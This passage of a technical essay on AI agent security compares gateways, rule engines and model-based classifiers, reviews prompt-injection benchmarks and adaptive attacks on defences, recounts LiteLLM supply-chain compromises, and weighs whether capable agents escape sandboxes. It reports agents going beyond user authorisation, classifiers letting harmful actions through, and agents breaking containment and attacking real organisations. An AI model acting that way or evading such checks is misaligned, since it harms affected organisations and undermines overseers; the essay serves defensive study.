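| Credential store | Holds provider keys and database passwords | Keys to many services leak at once |
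| Log | Records calls and verdicts | Private text leaks, or nobody can reconstruct an attack |
| Model-based check | Judges calls that no rule describes | A persuasive text gets a harmful call approved |

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, any part of a tool that enforcement relies on must also be trusted. In a system with information-flow control, the labels and the code that propagates them must be trusted too. The paper recommends minimal, purpose-built components.

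Products tend to add features instead. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, gives programs one interface to more than 100 models. Its makers also offer gateways for tools and for agents, a router that picks a model for each request, and logging. Customers presumably want these features, which fits Smith's view that simplicity has no market. But a company that needs only the recipient rule also has to trust the rest of the code, unless it can leave that code out.

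### Flaws that an agent can look for

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a small mechanism so that people could inspect it line by line. It also gives an attacker less to search. If every 1,000 lines of code had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, independently of the rest, a rule engine of 2,000 lines would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one, and a gateway of 200,000 lines about 87%. Real flaws cluster, especially in code that reads untrusted input, so these numbers only illustrate how fast the risk grows with code size.

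An agent can look for such flaws, which most ordinary programs behind a gateway never do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls for every interface the model can reach to withstand hostile use, just as an operating system's kernel has to cope with any request from a hostile program. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in 2026 was hard to secure to this standard because it was a large, general-purpose product.

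An agent can help with the search. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Wiz had Claude Code search LiteLLM's code for places where a user's input could end up running as a program. They found several flaws, including one that let a caller open a tool session with an arbitrary credential. People chose the target and the goal, so this wasn't an agent attacking its own gateway. But an agent can now do much of the work of reading a large codebase, which used to take an attacker a lot of time.

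Isolation software has the same problem. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who became convinced that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a capable agent after seeing how often his own, running GPT-5.6-Cyber, succeeded. Even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gave the agent more code to attack. An organisation can at least switch off the features its agents don't need.

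Defenders can run the same searches before they release the software. But they have to fix every usable flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Finding them all is much more realistic in 2,000 lines of code than in 200,000.

### A rule engine and a model as judges

A reviewer can analyse the recipient rule completely because it has only two inputs and two outcomes. A tester can list the edge cases, such as a missing address or several recipients. For a larger set of rules, a solver can check whether any forbidden call would be allowed, as Progent's solver does when a policy changes.

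The rule still relies on the code that prepares its inputs. Anthropic gives an example from Cowork, which limits an agent to certain folders. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link before it checks the location. If it checks first, the agent can reach the outside file even though the rule is correct.

A rule can also check only the conditions written into it, whereas a model could detect that a draft describes the wrong customer's order. However, nobody has formally specified which actions such a model should allow in which circumstances, so there is nothing to verify it against. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts such models with cryptography, which also gives only probabilistic protection but derives its bounds from mathematical problems that are believed to be hard. A model's error rate is measured only on the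 cases somebody happened to test.

In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, read-only tools and edits inside the project run without review by a model, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

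The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
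| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if it goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared copies of a project when asked to tidy up. With both stages, auto mode catches about 83% of these actions. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions than the first stage alone, so Anthropic had to weigh false alarms against missed actions.

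The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later, so they weren't a random sample. Even with a random sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't mentioned overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A rule engine avoids this particular confusion because someone has to decide beforehand what counts as permission, and others can read that decision even if it is a bad one.

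Later tests gave very different figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the gap is so large that the classifier looks like a clear improvement on people approving prompts out of habit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

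BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises an outside stress test that found the opposite. The test varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage an action could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked (115 of 142). Of all 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier, which is a failure of mediation more than of judgement, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that did. Without a specification, each tester had to decide what a user had authorised. The tests also used different cases, so their results should not be averaged.

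The effect of improving a classifier is also hard to predict. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, a worthwhile improvement, but the code that collects the added context becomes part of what the company trusts.

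Willison remains unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, and wants coding agents to run in a deterministic sandbox by default. A sandbox is the right priority for limits that have to hold every time. But a sandbox that permits an agent to change a project can't distinguish a wanted change from a disastrous one. An imperfect AI judge is most useful for making that distinction.

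### One attempt and a hundred

Training the agent's own model to resist attacks is another probabilistic protection. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, for several possible reasons.

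Rounding could account for all of it. A true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at 0.06% give about 5.8%.

The attempts may also not be independent, because some targets are harder than others. Suppose that 92% of the test scenarios resist every attack, and that each attempt on the remaining 8% has a 1.25% chance of success. A single attempt then succeeds 0.1% of the time on average. After 100 attempts, an attacker would have broken about 72% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 5.7% of all scenarios. Further attempts would add little, since the total cannot exceed 8%.

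Adaptation should have the opposite effect and raise an attacker's chances. The measured rate combines all these effects, so nobody can use it to predict what 1,000 attempts or a more skilled attacker would achieve.

The second figure is more relevant for the support agent because anyone can open 100 tickets. A 5% chance of reaching the customer database is too high for a company to accept from its only protection, but it is a reasonable failure rate for one protection among several.

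Anthropic's latest models also did well in an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Without auto mode, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them, and with auto mode, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of them. But the attackers had optimised their attacks against Opus 4.7, so the results measure how well those attacks transfer to newer models, not how well the newer models would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

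### Custom parts and established ones

When Anthropic looked back over its products, it found that standard isolation software had been dependable. This software included the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines; seccomp, a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the kernel; and gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel. But the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had written itself, failed in the Cowork leak. Anthropic had expected its own code to be the weak point and had concentrated its reviews there.

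Its explanation is that the standard parts have survived years of attacks by well-resourced adversaries. This is persuasive, but it favors code that has withstood attack, whatever its size. A hypervisor is probably much larger than a proxy that compares destinations with a list. Small code that nobody has attacked may be riskier than large code that has survived many attacks, which complicates the advice to build a minimal component for the purpose.

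The Cowork failure is also weak evidence about code quality, because an established proxy with the same allowlist would have let the files through too. Reusing a mature component helps with flaws in the mechanism but not with a bad rule. A component with a good record could also still fail in the future, as the virtual machine test that Schneier quotes suggests.

LiteLLM is a clearer example of a custom part failing. It lets administrators write their own guardrails as code, which the gateway runs in a sandbox. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, records that code could escape the sandbox LiteLLM had written and run inside the gateway itself, with full administrator rights in the default container. An attacker normally needed a gateway administrator's credential first. LiteLLM replaced its sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing component.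 In September, Shriki reported another flaw in the same feature, so a company that doesn't use custom guardrails is probably safest running a gateway without that feature.

### When the gateway itself is compromised

Keeping provider keys in the gateway protects them from agents, but one break-in can then expose them all, and some gateways are easy to break into. When Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

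In other cases, the fault was in the code that was supposed to keep intruders out. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes a flaw in LiteLLM's check of callers' keys that, under certain conditions, let a caller without a valid key reach the gateway's database. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026), which includes an entry from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that attackers have exploited the flaw and that it could give them access to the credentials the gateway manages. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7.

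A company can also install a gateway that is already compromised. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace this to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its code before each release. LiteLLM hadn't specified which version of Trivy to use, and it apparently ran a compromised one. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions.

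PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and secrets in environment variables, where gateways often keep their provider keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the official container image was unaffected because it pinned its components to specific versions. So the attack hit people who had installed the Python package, directly or through other software, and missed many who ran LiteLLM as a gateway in the recommended way. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the attack.

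That same day, Willison pointed out that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the packages a project lists. If a project didn't specify a version, auto mode would not have stopped the agent from installing the malicious version.

LiteLLM began separating its tests, scans and publishing, and replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones. It also fixed the versions of its build tools and started signing releases. In October, it was compromised again. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the sequence:

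1. In May, a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an experimental platform on which LiteLLM ran its own agents. The company removed the file but never revoked the key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
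3. The attacker used this access to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to redirect the release process to malicious code, then started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other.

Releases normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had let any two engineers start and approve a release, to publish fixes more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the restriction anyway.

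Signing didn't help either. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed the malicious version. Checking signatures can reveal a package published outside the pipeline with stolen credentials, but not one made by an attacker who controls the pipeline.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

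A company that relies on LiteLLM therefore also relies on the supplier's scanner, release process and experimental agent platform, though none of them handles the company's traffic. It can reduce this dependence by pinning the version it runs and waiting a few days before updating. But waiting delays fixes, and the flaw in the key check needed a quick fix. A smaller gateway would need fewer urgent updates, so waiting would be less risky.

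### Adding a layer without adding much trust

Security engineers usually respond to unreliable parts by layering them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* organises its account of agent defences around layering, and argues that protecting components one by one can't address risks that arise from combining them. It also finds that agents with more components give attackers more routes between them, and the same reasoning applies to a gateway with many checks.

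A second layer helps less when it fails in the same cases as the first. If a set of rules misses 10% of harmful calls and a model-based check misses 17%, the two together miss 1.7% when their failures are independent. If the model misses everything that the rules miss, the two together still miss 10%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks developed separately against a model and its guard also worked against the two combined, so it isn't safe to multiply the rates.

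Anthropic designed auto mode's layers to fail independently. One check scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any. The classifier then judges the agent's next action without reading those results. To succeed, planted instructions have to get past the first check, mislead the agent and lead it to an action that the classifier accepts as authorised. This should be much harder than defeating either check alone.

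A security layer can also make things worse, as the Trivy scanner did at LiteLLM. It ran beside the publishing credentials, so its compromise did more damage than skipping the scan would have. LiteLLM's custom guardrails had the same weakness, because code that escaped the sandbox gained the gateway's rights.

In both cases, the layer had access it didn't need. A scanner has to read code and report problems, and a guardrail has to read a call and return a verdict. If each runs separately, holds no credentials and can only refuse, an attacker who takes one over can let through what it would have stopped and see whatever data it was reading, but the other layers still work. Least privilege therefore lets designers add layers while keeping the part that must never fail fairly small.

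Each added check wrongly blocks some legitimate calls and has to be maintained. If three independent checks each wrongly block 1% of legitimate calls, together they block almost 3%.

In auto mode, the classifier does more than refuse actions, since it can also let through actions that would otherwise wait for a person. The classifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base for any damage that nothing else prevents. Anthropic recommends treating it as one layer inside a sandbox, which limits how much depends on it.

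For the support agent, the company could put the recipient rule and the ticket credentials in a small component of their own. A separate model could read each draft and hold back any that seemed to describe another customer's order, but it would have no keys and no way to send anything. If an attacker fooled the model, the email could still go only to the customer on the ticket, and the database would still release only that customer's record.

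## How well enforcement outside the model has held up

If the company builds that small component for its support agent, it would still want to know how often attackers get past such controls. Researchers have measured this mostly on one benchmark, AgentDojo, and often with attacks written before the defence existed.

### AgentDojo and the first results

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each security test takes place in one of these environments and pairs one user task, such as paying a bill, with one attacker's goal, such as sending money to a particular account. The agent receives the task from the user and encounters the attacker's instruction in some of the data its tools return.

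| Environment | User tasks | Attackers' goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Ordinary code scores each test by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards, for example to check whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a model as the judge because an instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility is the share of user tasks it completes. Both figures are needed because a gateway that blocked every call would stop all attacks but be useless.

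Progent checks each tool call against rules that a model writes for the task. Its designers, Shi and colleagues, reported that in their tests it reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o while maintaining utility. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero.

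When testing Progent, Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They also corrected the results of one Slack attack by hand, because the benchmark counted blocked calls as successful attacks. The correction seems right and the exclusion is defensible, but the exclusion removes a type of attack that Progent can't stop.

The 1.0% comes from a setting in which Progent automatically approved every expansion of its policy, to imitate a careless user. This setting removes the guarantee that the agent's rights cannot grow without approval, so the figure mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. When Progent kept its first policy for the whole task, attack success was 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, it was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer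 would have few requests to answer.

CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before anything reads untrusted data, solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. That threat model doesn't cover attacks that only change the text a user reads. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

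### The limits of a fixed set of attacks

AgentDojo's standard attack puts the attacker's goal into the same message template in all 629 tests. A filter that recognised the template could get a perfect score and still miss the same requests worded differently. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks.

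A real attacker can study a defence and choose an attack to suit it. The company therefore needs to know the success rate of the best attack someone can find, which may be far higher than the average over old attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive testing, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, has overturned many reported results for defences inside the model.

Progent's rules should be harder to defeat in this way, because they check a call's name and arguments, not the text that led to it. Rewording an injection doesn't change whether the rules allow a payment to a stranger. An attacker has to either achieve the goal with a call the policy already permits or get the policy-writing model to permit more.

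Shi and colleagues, who designed Progent, tried three adaptive attacks on the part of it that updates its policy and found that attack success rose only marginally. This is encouraging, but designers may overlook the same weaknesses when they attack a system as when they build it.

### An outside reproduction of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which develops its own agent security tools, tested Progent with a much smaller model. Qwen2.5-7B acted as the agent and wrote the policies. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every attacker goal, and repeated the study three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, authorised step, so that the model might write a policy allowing it.

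| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced attack success to about a sixth of its undefended level, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. The workspace environment did not test Progent, because the agent ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence. Excluding it raises average attack success to about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

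The adaptive result is weak evidence because it comes from one small model and one hand-written attack template. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey it. The study didn't test this by running the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so it's unclear whether Progent resisted a good attack or the attack was poor.

Progent also had much larger drawbacks here than in its designers' tests. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. A stronger model would probably write policies that block less legitimate work.

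### Stronger adaptive tests

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to automate the attacks. The model wrote an injection, received feedback on whether it worked and tried again, for six rounds per target. The researchers tested ten defences with five main models. The table shows results for four of the defences with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
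|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters text the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, with a model judging some instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard would have looked perfect in a test that used only the fixed attack. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed text that the agent needed, which reduced the number of ordinary tasks it completed by a quarter to a half.

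Ma and colleagues tested five defences that had kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero, and only Progent held up against the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent, a baseline that the June reproduction lacked. Progent reduced utility by at most seven percentage points.

Progent cut attack success about 40-fold in its designers' test but only six- or sevenfold in the two outside tests. The models and attacks differed across the tests, so these ratios aren't directly comparable. A company considering Progent would still be wise to plan for the smaller improvement.

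CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It tracks where data came from, so rewording an injection shouldn't help an attacker as long as CaMeL's policy is correct. But it caused the largest loss of utility on four of the five models, so the small gap between 77% and 84% is a poor guide to how much utility CaMeL would lose with another model.

A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence, so even a useless filter would have appeared to work.

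Attacks succeeded more often when users left more for the agent to decide. Ma and colleagues compared three kinds of request: those that state the action and all its details, those that leave details such as an amount to be found in a document, and those that leave the action itself open, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of tests with fully stated requests and 54.2% of tests with open ones. When the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, an attacker's request can pass as ordinary content.

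Progent kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request. For many open requests, its policy allowed only tools that read data, so an injection couldn't make the agent change anything. The support agent also handles open requests, because each ticket determines what it should do. A read-only policy would protect the company's data but also stop the agent from issuing a legitimate refund.

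Ma and colleagues didn't tell the attacking model which defence it faced, so it could adapt but couldn't study Progent's code or policies. An attacker who had studied them might do better.

Defences were generally easier to beat when a model made decisions while the agent worked. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a similar pattern for CoDA, a design that enforces a policy on an agent. No adaptive attack succeeded against the enforced policy. When a model selected the policy, attackers succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios, but never in the other three environments.

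Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to review actions, has also failed under attack. Willison describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command.

AgentDojo also doesn't test whether an agent can bypass the gateway. Its agents can affect the simulated world only through the tools provided, so a check on those tools covers every action. A real agent may have a shell, a forgotten credential or a second network route, so a gateway with a perfect AgentDojo score could still be easy to bypass in a company's network.

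*INFUSE* (2026) comes closer to those conditions by testing versions of Progent and CaMeL adapted to an agent that writes free-form shell commands. To apply Progent's rules, the researchers had to break each command into simpler operations. They limit their conclusions to these adaptations, so the results don't show how well either original system would control a shell.

### Eleven attacks sorted by principle

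*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real products, rather than the attacks researchers stage for benchmarks, and marks in a table which security principles each one violated. The written descriptions of the attacks give slightly different counts than the table.

| Principle | Marked in the table | Named in the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
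| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 1 |

The differences come from three attacks:

- In the SpAIware attack, planted instructions entered ChatGPT's long-term memory and caused it to leak later conversations. The description includes least privilege, but the table doesn't.
- In the AgentFlayer attack, a malicious work ticket led Cursor to leak secrets. The description adds complete mediation and tamper resistance to the two principles in the table.
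- In an attack on ChatGPT Operator, a web-browsing agent, planted text led the agent to copy personal data to an attacker's page. The table adds human error, which the description of the violation doesn't mention.

These four disagreements in 55 entries don't change the overall picture, but they show that the labels depend on judgement. A second group of experts could reveal how much by labelling the same attacks independently.

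The table has no column for fail-safe defaults or economy of mechanism, so it can't show how often attacks involve either. SpAIware could have counted as a failure of defaults, because the ChatGPT app could contact any server whether or not the user's request required it.

Information flow is the least informative label because it applies to every attack. Nearly every prompt injection involves untrusted text influencing an action or private data reaching a stranger. The label would be more useful if the sample also included attacks that failed because a product controlled information flow.

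The sample is narrow too. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. The counts partly reflect which weaknesses he looks for, so they can't show that information flow fails almost twice as often as least privilege across all agents.

Labels that experts assign after an attack can show that old principles describe new failures well, but not that following a principle would have stopped the attack. To test that, someone would have to repair the product, repeat the attack and let the attacker adapt. For several of the eleven cases, the paper says that a complete repair depends on unsolved research problems.

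### The dispute over very capable models

In most of these tests and cases, an outsider's text misleads the agent, but a very capable agent might instead attack the gateway itself. Cryptographer Matthew Green's essay *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026) discusses this problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites him for the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it.

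Green also worries about agents that influence each other. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green suggests that email, Slack and shared documents could connect ordinary agents the way shared package storage connected OpenAI's. He argues that these connections supply the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads from one system to the next. If he is right, confining each agent separately isn't enough.

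Recent tests support the premise that models can find the necessary flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a complete attack. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

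AISI's experts build the vulnerabilities into these ranges. The ranges also lack the active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts of a well-defended network. The range tested attacks on a company network, which differs from escaping a small, purpose-built monitor. The results show that gateway designers should expect skilled attacks, but they don't show that every gateway will fail.

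Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers challenges involving real software and hardware. In September 2026, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the top category, "Elite". There may therefore have been software that Astra couldn't break at the time, but its large improvement over Sol makes it risky to count on that for long.

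*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the known failures came from incomplete implementations. On this view, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face doesn't show that complete controls would have failed, because OpenAI's controls had a gap.

Other incidents fit this reply. Willison reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left a connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out of anything. It used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek believes even an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped OpenAI's sandbox and attacked most networks.

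CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes a case where an agent's permissions were too broad. They specified which booking service the agent could call, but not whose reservations it could change. A perfect sandbox would not have helped, because the agent was allowed to reach the service.

People also disagree about what the OpenAI incident means. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* places it among earlier surprises in computer security, such as the Morris worm of 1988. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* objects to treating it only as an engineering failure. It argues that models were training while the agents' message board was active, and that this created a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour.

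The engineering failures were real, and the agents were able to find them. Agents got around OpenAI's first repairs within a day of the evaluations resuming. Engineering failures and agent capability are compatible explanations, because a capable agent may find gaps in an implementation that looks complete to its designers.

Both positions are also hard to disprove. An expert can blame any break-in on an incomplete implementation by naming a principle that the system violated, while a sceptic can respond to any successful defence by saying that a better model would have got through.

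### Evidence that could separate the two sides

A useful test would require the defenders to first publish the policy, list the trusted computing base and state which actions count as a breach. They would also declare the implementation complete, so that they couldn't call it unfinished after a failure. Testers would then give a series of increasingly capable models the gateway's source code, a large budget and the goal of escaping.

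The tests should include both a small, purpose-built monitor and a large general-purpose product. If stronger models break the large product more often but never break the small one, the problem is mainly implementation. If each generation of models also breaks the small monitor more often, Green's side has the better case.

A breach supports the view that capable models defeat whatever confines them if the agent exploited an unknown flaw in the monitor's own code, but counts against it if the agent used a forgotten network connection. If the agent did harm through an action that the policy allowed, the policy was wrong, and the breach provides little evidence about the strength of the container.

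After each breach, the defenders would repair the flaw and the testers would start again. If the time between breaches grew, that would suggest that usable flaws were running out. OpenAI's experience in July suggests the opposite, but it involved hurried repairs to a service that was not designed to withstand such attacks.

A test with no escapes would need many runs to be convincing. If an agent has a 1% chance of escaping in each independent run, there is about a 5% chance that it never escapes in 300 runs. At that rate, a company that starts 1,000 agents a day would have about ten escapes a day.

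Such tests are also dangerous, because if the container fails, it releases an agent that has been told to break out. The testers would need a second, independent container around the first, which even specialists find difficult. AISI has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In October 2026, AISI described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.
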